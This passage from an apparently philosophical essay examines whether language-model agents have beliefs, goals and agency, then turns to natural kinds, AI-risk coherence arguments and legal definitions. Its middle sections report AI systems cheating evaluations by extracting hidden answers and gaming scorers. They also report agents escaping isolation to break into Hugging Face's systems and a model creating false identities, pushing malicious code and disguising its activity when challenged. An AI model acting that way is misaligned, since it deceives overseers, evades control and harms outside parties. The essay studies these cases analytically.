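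The agreement between theories gives the verdict on language-model agents less support than it seems to, because many of these theories also attribute beliefs and desires to much simpler systems, including some that produce no language. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept this, but someone who finds it absurd can reject the theories instead of accepting the verdict. Whether the entries that the programmers called "desires" are desires depends on whether they do what desires do, not on the label. We could test this by deleting the sentence about the party and watching whether the invitations stop, which is much easier than looking for a goal inside a neural network, as Arghal and colleagues did.

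### The case against agency

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) deny that language models are autonomous agents. They apply the conditions that Barandiaran and others proposed in 2009, under which an agent must maintain itself, have its own norms and be the source of its interactions.

They think a language model clearly fails the first two. It doesn't produce or maintain itself, and it's unclear whether "itself" would mean the text it is processing, the mathematical operations or the hardware. Nothing is at stake for it either. Its developers chose the objective that shaped it in training, and it doesn't fall apart if it answers badly.

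Barandiaran and Almendros think language models only partly fail the third condition. A model responds to a prompt and doesn't start anything by itself. But each word it writes becomes part of its next input, and tools and memory increase this effect, so a system can to some extent direct its own later behaviour. They compare a model that relies on such additions to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and regains his agency by writing himself notes. If notes can restore his agency, it is less obvious why they can't give a language model any. Barandiaran and Almendros would have to answer that he is still a living person with his own reasons for reading them.

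"Transforming Agency" calls a language model an "interlocutor automaton" and describes it as a library that talks. The model's output has the structure of purposeful speech because people wrote the training text for their own purposes.

Their account of how language models work is much like the one in *AI Wellbeing*. They even concede that if thinking is computation on representations of the world, language models "can comfortably be characterized as agents". The disagreement is over whether an agent has to be a self-maintaining system with something to lose.

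A variation on their argument shows how hard this can be to judge. Suppose a language-model agent must earn the money for its own servers, and its owner will delete it if the money runs out. Bad decisions threaten its existence, but it still doesn't make or repair its own parts, and the owner could cancel the arrangement at any time. A corporation that depends on one bank for its loans is in a similar position. Someone who counts the corporation as self-maintaining needs a reason not to count the software as well.

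Some of their other claims, which concern performance and rest on evidence up to mid-2025, have held up less well. They write that models never recognize their mistakes unless prompted, that agents score far below humans on tests of practical tasks, and that it is too early to say whether such systems can even behave as if they were agents. Even if all of these claims are now false, the argument about self-maintenance is unaffected.

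### Does the goal have to come from the system?

Another objection is that the goals of language models are never really their own. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) develops this objection for deception. Suppose a program tosses two coins to decide whether to announce that it will trade on inside information and whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and keep quiet about it. This looks like a plan to deceive, but the coin tosses produced it regardless of whether it would mislead anyone.

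A language model might differ from the coins in this respect. If it favours a false answer only when doing so protects its gains, that is evidence that the benefit of misleading people affects what it says. Shkolnikov counts such behaviour as deceit if the system intends to mislead, even if its objective came from someone else. But he denies that this shows agency in the deception, because the strategy or objective may have come from the prompt or the training data. He compares the system to a person who reads out a misleading script that someone else wrote.

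He applies this to an experiment in which GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. The experimenters didn't tell GPT-4 to lie, but they gave it the role, the pressure to perform and the tip. More permissive or more discouraging instructions also changed how often it made the trade. Shkolnikov concludes that the experiment shows a character behaving deceitfully, not a model forming its own deceptive objective.

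This is a good warning about what such experiments establish, but an outside origin can't by itself stop a goal from being the system's own. Everything a trained system does comes from its training and its inputs, so if both count as outside sources, no trained system could have its own goals. People also get many of their desires from evolution, parents and employers, and a corporation's founders usually choose its purpose. An employee who finds a new way to carry out an assigned task is still an agent. For most purposes, it seems more useful to ask how firmly a system now holds a goal, for example whether it keeps pursuing the goal after someone withdraws the instruction.

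### What tools and memory add

A language model without tools has trouble keeping even a simple intention. Shkolnikov imagines asking one to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". If we turn off the randomness in how the model picks its words, it will be in exactly the same state every time we do this. If we then turn the randomness back on and ask for the number, the model may say 7 in one run and 3 in the next, so it can't have settled on either before we asked. A language-model agent could write the number in a file first and look it up later, so its earlier choice would determine the answer.

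Tools also affect how readily we can attribute beliefs to a system. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan notes that a simple chatbot can't look to see whether a pot is full of water. He thinks we can gradually use the word "belief" with less caution as engineers add images, tools and perhaps a robot body. He also suggests in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* that a longer lifetime and a lasting memory might make it more legitimate to speak of a system's needs and desires.

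This is how the two systems compare on the six features used earlier to score the test cases:

| | Language model without tools | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on its surroundings | only if someone uses its text | edits files, sends messages and runs programs |
| Adjusts to results | only if someone reports them | receives the results of its own actions |
| Reaches an outcome by different routes | can suggest another route | can try another route when one fails |
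| Compares options by their consequences | can do so in writing | can also test some of the options |
| Responds to reasons | can revise what it says | can also revise what it does |
| Keeps itself going | no | normally no, since people run and pay for it |

The largest differences are in the first three rows. In the next two rows, much of the ability comes from the model, and the tools mainly provide better evidence about that ability, because we can check whether a system's actions match its stated reasons for acting.

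### Long tasks as evidence of sustained pursuit

A system that gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from errors will finish a 50-step task only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Success on long tasks is therefore some evidence that a system keeps track of its goal and repairs its own mistakes.

The best-known measurements of this kind come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that an agent succeeds at 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this isn't how long the agent runs. An agent might take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a person eight hours, which would not show that it can pursue a goal all day.

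METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) obtained three very different estimates because the model often cheated. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to one task.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
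|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. It says prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the results partly depend on the system around the model. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

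The estimates differ partly because they measure success at different goals. Cheating is a failure if the goal is to solve the task as its designers intended, but it may be an effective way to pursue a passing score. A system could therefore score low on the first goal while persistently pursuing the second, and we can't tell from a single time horizon which goal it has.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

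In July 2026, many of the agents OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examined about 1,300 transcripts. They report that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack.

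Nobody had told them to do this. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, not to steal answers.

The most interesting detail for the question of agency is that the agents mistakenly thought the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. METR understands that OpenAI had no such check in place, and that the agents could have passed with answers they already had. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to make cheating appear legitimate. This is much easier to explain if we suppose that they wanted to pass and falsely believed in the check than if we mention only how the scorer actually worked. On an interpretive theory of belief, this is about as strong as behavioural evidence of belief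 can be.

The goal also outlasted individual agents. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agent that started the main message board passed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. Other agents joined experiments that risked failing their own tasks, or deliberately ended their own runs, to get information for the rest. This behavior doesn't fit well with the idea that each agent was trying to preserve itself. The group may be a better candidate for agency, as it divided up the work and had coordinators and rules for sharing resources, much like a corporation. Or the common goal may reflect a tendency in the weights, since a single internal OpenAI model produced most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol only about 5%.

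The agents also wrote down reasons. According to METR, they recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined. People also ignore good reasons, so doing this doesn't show that a system can't respond to reasons. The written reasoning might still leave out some of what produced the behaviour. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, even though they tried to deceive the scorer.

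The investigation had serious limits. The researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and they couldn't run the main model themselves. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says the report discloses any redactions important to its conclusions. The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. The findings are therefore good evidence that the agents flexibly pursued a passing score, but weak evidence about where that goal came from.

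A second case from 2026 also raises the question of where a system's goals come from. Fourie cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on tests of Mythos 5, a then-unreleased Anthropic model. The model created false identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie regards this as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which a system adopts because they help with the goal it was given. Shkolnikov could reply that the main objective still came from outside, but the response to the challenge at least suggests the model considered what other people would believe.

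### Which disagreements are about facts?

Experiments could settle several questions in this dispute. To find out whether a goal persists, we can withdraw the instruction, restart the system or replace the model, and see whether the behaviour continues. If it continues with a new model but stops when we erase the system's notes, the goal was stored in the notes. Changing only a represented goal would show whether it guides behaviour. We could test whether an agent's stated reasons matter by removing the reason it gives for joining an attack and checking whether it still joins.

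These experiments would not settle whether an agent must maintain itself or whether its goals must originate inside it. Consciousness raises both a factual question and a conceptual one, because we don't know whether any of these systems are conscious, and philosophers disagree about whether belief and desire require consciousness.

In the earlier scoring example, the language-model agent received only half marks for comparing options and for responding to reasons. If we take the July transcripts as evidence that it does both and give it full marks, its score rises from 15 to 18 on the original weights for the six features, from 12 to 18 on the philosopher's weights, and from 10 to 12 on the biologist's. But on the biologist's weights, 12 is the highest possible score for anything that doesn't keep itself going. If the biologist sets the threshold at 13, the system won't count as an agent,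 however well it turns out to plan or reason.

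## What can be inferred from calling a system an agent?

Someone who learns that an unfamiliar animal is a bird can guess that it has a beak and hatched from an egg, because some features of birds are evidence of others. Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, uses round green things, such as some apples, unripe oranges and tennis balls, as an example of a category whose members share only the features that define it. Someone who learns that an unfamiliar object is round and green can therefore guess almost nothing else about it, which makes the category less useful than "bird".

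People who call a system an agent often expect it to have features they haven't observed. If it plans, they may also expect it to have desires, protect itself or resist control. These expectations are reasonable only if such features tend to occur together, as the features of birds do.

### Features that share a cause

The philosopher Richard Boyd tried to explain why some categories support such guesses. In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991), he describes homeostatic property clusters, which are sets of features that often occur together because some mechanism keeps them together, much as the body keeps its temperature steady. His main example is a biological species. Tigers resemble each other in anatomy and behaviour partly because they interbreed, which spreads the same genes through the population. An animal can lack some of the typical features,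 such as stripes or a fourth leg, and still be a tiger.

This differs from a simple cluster concept, whose features people choose, because scientists have to discover which features belong to the cluster and how much each one matters by finding out what the mechanism does. Those discoveries would provide another source of weights for the scoring formula, besides cue validity. Boyd contrasts "gene", whose definition should depend almost entirely on such discoveries, with "fish fork", whose definition can be largely arbitrary. Being legally married in New York is a mixture, because it requires consent, which psychologists can study, and a properly ordained minister or other official, which is a matter of convention.

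Boyd's clusters still have gray areas. New species develop through intermediate populations, so a definition that assigned every animal to exactly one species would hide an important fact about evolution.

Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, welcomes Boyd's theory but objects to equating its property clusters with family resemblances, because Wittgenstein was contrasting words like "game" with the names of species. If Hacking is right, "agent" could lack a classical definition in two ways. Agents could be like games, which have overlapping similarities but no common cause, or like tigers, which have a common cause that lets us predict some of their features from others.

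A natural kind doesn't have to be one of Boyd's clusters. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, argue that his theory neglects many kinds, and Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, thinks the clusters explain what holds some natural kinds together rather than what a natural kind is. So "agency" might name another sort of natural kind even if no mechanism unites its features. But without some connection between the features, there is little reason to infer one from another.

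### What could hold agency together?

An obvious possible explanation for why the features of agency occur together in animals is that they help an animal stay alive. An animal has one body to feed and keep intact, and natural selection favoured ancestors that did this well enough to reproduce. Sensing food, moving towards it, going round obstacles and avoiding injury all help with this task, so they tend to evolve together. Long-term planning is less closely linked, since jellyfish survive without it, but animals that can plan use the ability partly to stay alive.

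A language model has no bodily needs, but after it learns to predict text, its developers usually train it further to give answers or complete tasks that score highly. Long tasks require several abilities at once, such as noticing mistakes and trying another approach, so this training may produce those abilities together. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, treats agency as central to the development of intelligence in both natural and artificial systems. If that is right, at least some features of agency should become more common as systems improve.

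Self-protection is different, because people normally keep these systems running. But a learned system could acquire it in two other ways. The first is by imitation, since most characters in human writing both make plans and want to stay alive. A model trained on that writing may reproduce the combination without the evolutionary pressures that first produced it. The second is through planning, since a system that plans how to complete a task may predict that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing.

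Developers can weaken either link with further training. In Hao and Ho's experiment, a little training changed how often models said they would refuse shutdown. Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ended their own runs, so they were planning without protecting themselves. This evidence gives us little reason to assume that the mechanism in animals has an equivalent in learned systems, though it doesn't rule out a common mechanism there.

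### A numerical example

Suppose we check 1,000 adults and 1,000 AI systems for two features: the ability to plan a complicated project and a tendency to protect oneself from destruction or shutdown. The figures are invented.

| | Adults | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Plans and protects itself | 950 | 120 |
| Plans only | 5 | 480 |
| Protects itself only | 30 | 20 |
| Neither | 15 | 380 |

Of the 955 adults who can plan, 950 (99.5%) protect themselves. Someone who assumes that AI systems are similar will expect the same of about 597 of the 600 systems that can plan. Only 120 (20%) protect themselves, so the prediction is wrong for at least 477 systems.

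The reverse inference, that a system can't plan because it doesn't protect itself, is also misleading. Of the 20 adults who don't protect themselves, 5 can plan (25%), compared with 480 of the 860 AI systems that don't (56%). Someone who concludes that an AI system probably can't plan because it shows no sign of self-protection will therefore underestimate it more often than not.

Planning is still some evidence of self-protection in the AI systems, since only 20 of the 400 that can't plan protect themselves, or 5%. The mistake is to carry over the strength of the connection from one population to another. How much of it we should carry over depends on how likely it is that the same mechanism is at work. If c is the probability that it is, and b is the probability that a planning system protects itself without that mechanism, then:

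P(protects itself | plans) = 0.995c + b(1 − c)

With b = 0.1, the result is 0.91 if c is 0.9, 0.55 if c is 0.5, and 0.19 if c is 0.1. We learn almost nothing about c from the thousand adults, and would learn more from testing a few dozen AI systems.

### The assumption of a hidden nature

Some evidence suggests that people are prone to this kind of mistake. In experiments published in 1989, the psychologist Frank Keil described an operation in which someone dyed a raccoon black with a white stripe and put a bag of smelly stuff under its tail. Adults and older children said it was still a raccoon, although it looked like a skunk. But when Keil described a coffeepot that someone had altered to look and work like a bird feeder, people said it was now a bird feeder. The textbook chapter *Knowledge* concludes that people think animals, but not artifacts, have an essence, meaning a hidden nature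 that makes them what they are. Psychologists call belief in such an essence psychological essentialism.

Lance Rips also tried to separate this supposed nature from resemblance in 1989. In one of his stories, toxic waste makes a bird-like creature look and act like an insect. It then mates with one of its original kind and has bird-like offspring. People rated the creature from 1 for the original category to 10 for the new one. They gave it about 7.1 for typicality but 4.5 for membership, so they thought it more typical of an insect but slightly more likely to be a bird.

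In another story, bird-like young naturally grow into insect-like adults. People rated the young about 3.2 for typicality and 5.8 for membership, the opposite pattern. These results are hard to explain if similarity to a prototype determines both judgments.

But the membership ratings are close to the middle of the scale, which might mean that people were unsure or that different people gave opposite answers. When other psychologists repeated the experiment with 32 students, they found the same gap between typicality and membership, but also large differences between individuals. The gap disappeared when separate groups rated typicality and membership. When the story didn't mention offspring, most people classified the creature by how it looked and behaved.

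Most people in these later experiments therefore didn't seem to believe in one unchanging essence. They may have thought about causes roughly as Boyd does, so that a deep enough change to the creature's insides could change what it was. Khalidi describes similar evidence about water. People call sewer water "water" but don't call tea "water", even when they think the tea contains more H₂O.

Believing that the members of a category share an essence or a common cause is often useful, because it leads people to look for features they can't yet see. It becomes a problem when they assume the essence or cause exists without checking. Someone who thinks planning is a sign of an inner "agency" that also produces desires and self-protection will take one impressive plan as evidence of those too.

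These experiments used animals, and the coffeepot result suggests that people might classify AI systems by what they do, as with other artifacts. But AI systems, unlike coffeepots, can describe their plans in the first person, which might lead people to treat them more like animals. To test this, researchers could tell people that a system plans well and ask what else they expect of it, then call it an agent and ask again.

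### Weak goals and strong goals

Some arguments about AI risk use "goal-directed" in a way that invites the same mistake. A simplified version goes like this:

1. Advanced AI systems will be goal-directed.
2. Goal-directed systems try to gain control of whatever could help them reach their goals.
3. So advanced AI systems will try to gain control of whatever could help them.

The first premise is easy to accept if "goal-directed" means only that a system tends to bring about some outcome. The second is plausible if the term means that a system consistently takes every worthwhile opportunity to bring about that outcome. The conclusion follows only if the term means the same thing in both premises.

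Grace (2022) raises this objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction). She agrees that a utility maximizer, a system that always chooses the action with the best expected result on a fixed scale of value, might want to control almost everything. Suppose one such system wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but they would still compete for the energy to make them.

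Grace calls a system that pushes towards a goal without being a utility maximizer a pseudo-agent. Exact utility maximization takes more computation than any physical system can do, so every real agent is a pseudo-agent to some degree. She imagines a series of thermostats. The first only switches the heating, and a later one also operates the windows. The last takes any good opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, such as paying for research or building a mining empire. She doubts that the series forms a single scale, because a system could be consistent in its choices without having any tendency to make itself more consistent.

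A system near the weak end could still be very useful. Grace describes one that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It works in many circumstances, but it doesn't search for new ways to tidy the house, and nothing pushes it to become more single-minded. It would be goal-directed by some behavioural measures, but we couldn't infer that it would stop people from switching it off.

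*Philosophy*, a contribution to the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that pitches for AI safety shift between two senses of "agency". The thin sense is roughly the ability to make and carry out plans, while the richer one includes flexibly influencing many kinds of objects and other agents. The ability to plan doesn't justify the worries associated with the richer sense. Ngo's list of traits would help distinguish the two senses, because it separates planning from coherence and from concern with distant effects.

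The conclusion could still be true despite the shift. There may be a good reason to expect weakly goal-directed systems to become strongly goal-directed, and defenders of the argument have proposed three reasons.

### Would inconsistent systems become consistent?

The first reply is that inconsistent preferences are costly. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a dollar for each swap it prefers. It starts with an apple and pays to swap it for a cherry, then the cherry for a banana, then the banana for an apple. It now has the same apple and three dollars less. Philosophers call this a money pump.

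John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a system whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function. A coherence argument combines this theorem with the claim that systems that violate the conditions will lose resources. Such systems therefore have a reason to change themselves, and others have a reason to replace them, until they behave like utility maximizers.

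One of the conditions is completeness, which means that for any two options, the system prefers one or values them equally. In *Agency is not a natural kind (and why that might matter for alignment)*, a 2026 LessWrong post, the philosopher SJ Beard points out that money pumps don't show why a system must have complete preferences. Following Derek Parfit, Beard imagines someone who would rather be a good writer than a bad one but has no preference between being a good writer and a good lawyer.

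This person could still end up worse off by swapping careers whenever they have no preference between them. They might go from good writer to good lawyer, and then to slightly worse writer. They can avoid this by refusing any swap that isn't a definite improvement. If the only way to become a better writer is to practise law for a year, that rule would hold them back, unless they look ahead to where a series of swaps will end. So a person can avoid exploitation without ranking every option on one scale.

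Almost any behaviour, including following this rule, can be described as maximizing something if we are free to choose what. Utility maximization in this broad sense doesn't imply an interest in controlling resources.

Grace adds that attempts to become consistent may fail. For example, a system might prefer apples to bananas, be indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. Suppose it notices the conflict over oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. It now treats bananas, oranges and pears as equally good, but still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are as inconsistent as before.

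Coherence arguments identify a real pressure toward consistent preferences, since losing money through a cycle of trades is bad for almost any goal. However, they don't show how strong the pressure is, or that it acts on a system that nobody is trying to exploit and that can't change itself.

### Would training or customers select for strong goals?

According to the second reply, training favours systems that search for ways to reach an outcome. A house-tidying system with a separate rule for every combination of 30 yes-or-no facts about its surroundings would need over a billion rules (2³⁰). A system that works out what would make the house tidier could manage with far less and cope with houses it had never seen.

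This makes training on varied tasks unlikely to produce a literal list of reflexes. But a network can learn general rules that cover many situations without searching, so we can't conclude that it searches just because a list would be too long. Even a system that does search may do so only within its assigned task. Grace guessed in 2022 that the systems of the time were closer to collections of reflexes, and said she didn't know what training most naturally produces.

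The agents in the Hugging Face break-in are evidence against extending Grace's guess to current systems, because they found new and strange routes to a passing score. They showed more than weak goal-directedness, at least during the test. It's less clear that they were close to the strong end of her scale, since we don't know whether any of them would have pursued the score, or anything else, outside the test.

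The third reply is that people will pay for strong goal-directedness. A customer who can just give the system an objective doesn't have to decide each step. One commenter on Beard's post gives the example of a "CEO-bot" that can run a company by itself. Even if careful developers don't build one, somebody else will have a financial reason to.

Grace accepts that customers want systems that take over this kind of strategy, but thinks this demand is limited. If strong maximizers tend to do damage whenever someone states their objective slightly wrong, customers won't want them. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. She expects the market to settle on less than maximal agency, but still more than is good for society, because some of the damage falls on people other than the customers.

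This argument is convincing for damage that customers notice in time. It doesn't cover systems that perform well until they are in a position to do great harm, or companies that take risks because they fear that a competitor will. Grace also describes a possible future in which most demand is for systems that only transform inputs, and companies easily avoid building agents. That future looks less likely now that developers sell language-model agents.

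Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave Grace a shorter reply: narrow systems that don't optimize can exist but won't matter. This changes the argument's first premise, which in Grace's outline is that any given superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed. Soares needs only some strongly goal-directed systems to exist, but he also has to show that they could defeat or outcompete all the others, even when people use the others to defend themselves.

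None of the three replies restores the original argument, because none shows that weak goal-directedness by itself makes a system seek control. They offer possible causes of strong goal-directedness instead. Grace similarly concludes that the forces toward goal-directedness have some strength and that disaster requires some level of it, but that nobody has measured either. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, a reader's response on LessWrong, shows why this matters, since its author would change their overall estimate of the risk if they came to doubt that superhuman systems will be goal-directed.

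### Is agency a natural kind?

Beard's post criticizes more than coherence arguments. Beard claims that agency is a construct rather than a natural kind, and that it is useful because it summarizes many other facts about how a system makes decisions. The summary works well for other people because we can ask what we would do in their place, but it may mislead us about AI systems, which make decisions differently. Beard thinks people who treat agency as a natural kind tend to assume that "real" agents maximize utility, and so see every actual human or animal as an imperfect version of that ideal.

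The commenters raised several objections:

- Edward asked which notion of natural kind Beard had in mind. On a view like W. V. Quine's, a concept that is useful in science can qualify, and agency seems no worse than many other concepts in biology. A stricter standard might rule out too much.
- He also argued that utility maximization belongs to theories of rationality, and that people can explain agency without mentioning it.
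- Roger thought that evolution makes agency a fairly natural concept, especially for organisms that can move, sense and manipulate things. He agreed that the utility maximizer is a drastic simplification.
- Jason worried that an argument against utility maximizers might lead people to give up the more general idea of goal-driven systems, which is useful for thinking about how AI could go wrong.

Karl, on the other hand, supported Beard, noting that something can be an agent in one sense and not in another.

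Beard replied to Edward that a natural kind should have a clear boundary, or at least a clear property that things have to some degree. That standard is too strict, because species don't have clear boundaries either. By Boyd's standard, agency is a natural kind if one mechanism keeps its features together. Roger's point suggests that one does in animals, but Beard may still be right that we can't assume the same for AI.

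Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, takes a position between the two, arguing that the usual sceptical arguments show only that agency is an essentially contested kind, as art is, and not that it has no nature. If so, disagreement about what agency is would be a normal part of having the concept, which might explain why philosophers keep arguing about it. But an engineer couldn't infer from this whether a system that plans will also protect itself.

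Beard replies to Jason that if people describe AI systems as ruthless pursuers of goals, the descriptions may end up in training data and make later systems more like that. By contrast, when the physicist Leo Szilard told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them, the advice was good for safety but had no effect on the uranium.

Hacking had described a similar loop in people, who change in response to how others classify them, so that the classification may have to change too. He took this as a reason not to treat categories of people as natural kinds. Boyd disagreed, because classifications affect people through ordinary causes. If Boyd is right, the loop that worries Beard could be the mechanism that makes the features of agency occur together in AI systems. These systems would plan and protect themselves because people had so often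 written that agents do both.

### Drawing boundaries that predict

Two essays on LessWrong suggest how to choose a category when the word alone doesn't determine it. In *Where to Draw the Boundary?* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people can't define categories however they like, because a good category groups things that really are similar. It is a mistake, for example, to list dolphins with salmon and trout as fish. In *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019), Zack Davis adds that the best category depends on what we want to predict. Dolphins and trout have similar shapes because both swim, so a word for finned swimmers could be useful, but we couldn't use it to predict which animals produce milk.

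If we take the earlier figures and put the adults and the AI systems that can plan into one category of "agents", 1,070 of its 1,555 members (69%) protect themselves. That rate is far too low for the adults and far too high for the AI systems, so two separate categories would predict self-protection better.

Dividing the systems further might improve predictions even more. Suppose developers trained 150 of the 600 planning systems on tasks where being shut down lost the system points, and 105 of those (70%) protect themselves, compared with only 15 of the other 450 (about 3%). Someone who wants to know whether a system will resist shutdown should then ask how its developers trained it, since knowing that it is an agent would give them only the average of 20%.

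Khalidi describes a similar possibility in psychology, where some researchers think that "memory" is too broad to be a natural kind but that "episodic memory" (of events) and "semantic memory" (of facts) may both be. He also explains why defining a category by a test doesn't establish that it is a kind. If intelligence is just whatever an IQ test measures, all we can infer from a high score is that someone did well on the test. Similarly, if "agent" means only a system that passes a planning test, we can't infer anything else about a system from calling it an agent until we find out what else such systems tend to do.

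## Why does law use definitions with fixed conditions, and do they remove gray areas?

Legal categories determine who must pay a tax, get a licence or stand trial, whereas a psychologist can replace "memory" with two narrower categories without changing anyone's legal duties. People therefore need to know their duties under the law in advance, and thousands of officials who have never met need to treat similar cases alike. For example, two tax inspectors shouldn't charge identical darts clubs different amounts, even though friends can disagree about whether darts is a sport.

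For these purposes, lawmakers sometimes deliberately depart from ordinary usage. California's wildlife code defines "fish" to include molluscs, crustaceans, other invertebrates and amphibians. This let legislators put frogs under the same rules as fish without having to believe that frogs are fish. In 2022 a state appeals court decided that bumble bees could also qualify for protection as fish. The definition had settled the status of frogs but raised a new question about insects, because the two sides in the case disagreed about whether "invertebrate" covered only animals that live in water.

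Fixed conditions also tend to fit their purpose imperfectly. If the purpose of a minimum driving age is to keep immature drivers off the road, a limit of 17 is over-inclusive because it bars some careful sixteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it lets some reckless forty-year-olds drive. These cases are not gray areas, since it is clear which side of the limit each driver is on. The complaint is that the limit gives the wrong result for that driver.

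### Rules and standards

Lawmakers could instead forbid people to drive if they are too immature to do it safely, and let the courts decide who that is. Lawyers call this a standard, and the age limit a rule. With a rule, lawmakers decide most of what the law requires before people act, while with a standard, a court decides most of it afterwards.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares their costs. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to investigate the problem first. Standards usually cost more to use, because each person has to work out what a court would decide, and then the court has to decide it. Suppose it costs $100,000 to write a rule and $20,000 to write a standard, and that each use costs $10 with the rule and $50 with the standard. After n uses, the total costs are:

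Rule: 100,000 + 10n

Standard: 20,000 + 50n

A rule and a standard cost the same at 2,000 uses. On these invented figures, a rule is cheaper for something like driving, which millions of people do, and a standard is cheaper for a dispute that comes up twice a year. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

He also separates this choice from the question of how detailed a law should be. "Drive at 30 miles per hour or less" is a simple rule, and a table of limits for different roads, vehicles and kinds of weather is a complicated one. The complicated rule may be much less over-inclusive, so the faults of simple rules don't necessarily apply to all rules.

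The distinction between rules and standards is also separate from the distinction between classical definitions and cluster concepts. If a government gives visas to applicants with at least 60 points and publishes how many points each qualification is worth, it is using a cluster concept as a rule. A law that makes people liable if and only if they fail to take reasonable care has a single necessary and sufficient condition, but it is a standard because a court has to decide what care was reasonable.

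### Vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) gives the best-known example in this debate, a hypothetical rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart calls the clear cases the core of the word's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. Cases in the penumbra share some features with the standard case but lack others or have additional ones. A judge cannot deduce from the rule how to decide these cases and so has to choose.

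Hart warns against hiding this choice behind a definition. A judge might pick out three features of a car: people normally use it on land, it can carry a person, and it can propel itself. If the judge makes these necessary and sufficient for being a vehicle, the rule will cover an electric toy car but not bicycles or airplanes. This definition is much more precise than the ordinary word, but nothing about the park gives a reason to adopt it.

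Hart also mentions *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), in which the Supreme Court decided that a law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines didn't apply to an airplane. He thinks judges who decide this way may believe that a criminal law should have the meaning that first comes to an ordinary person's mind, because that is fairer to the accused. This policy about giving people notice may be good or bad, but the word "vehicle" alone doesn't require it.

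Lon Fuller objected to Hart's account of the core. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) says Fuller took Hart to mean that the ordinary meaning of individual words determines which cases are clear. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asks what would happen if patriots wanted to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. He thinks ordinary cars are easy to exclude only because we can see roughly what the rule is for. A noisy car has to stay out whether the aim is to keep the park quiet or to protect pedestrians.

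Another of Fuller's examples is a law that sets a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. One man falls asleep sitting upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a late train. Another brings a blanket and pillow and settles down for the night, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Fuller suggests that a judge could fine the second man and release the first without being unfaithful to the law.

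The truck and the sleeping passenger are problems of over-inclusion rather than vagueness. A working truck is clearly a vehicle, and the passenger was certainly asleep. Fuller has shown that we may have reason to make exceptions even for clear cases, but not that those cases are unclear or that Hart was wrong to say that words have clear applications.

Interpreting laws by their purpose doesn't get rid of gray areas either, because a purpose can have borderline cases. A bicycle is quiet but can knock someone down, so whether the rule bans it from the park depends on which of Fuller's two purposes the rule serves. If judges punish people for violating a law's purpose, people have to guess that purpose correctly before they act. The man with the pillow could have read the law, noticed that he was still awake, and concluded that he wasn't breaking it.

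### What do people count as a vehicle?

Hart relied on his own sense of which cases are clear, whereas Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, asked other people. Tobia also tested dictionaries and corpora (large searchable collections of texts that show how people use a word), both of which American judges use to find a word's ordinary meaning. Lee and Mouritsen (2021), in *The Corpus and the Critics*, defend corpus searches as a remedy for the shortcomings of dictionaries, etymology and judges' intuitions.

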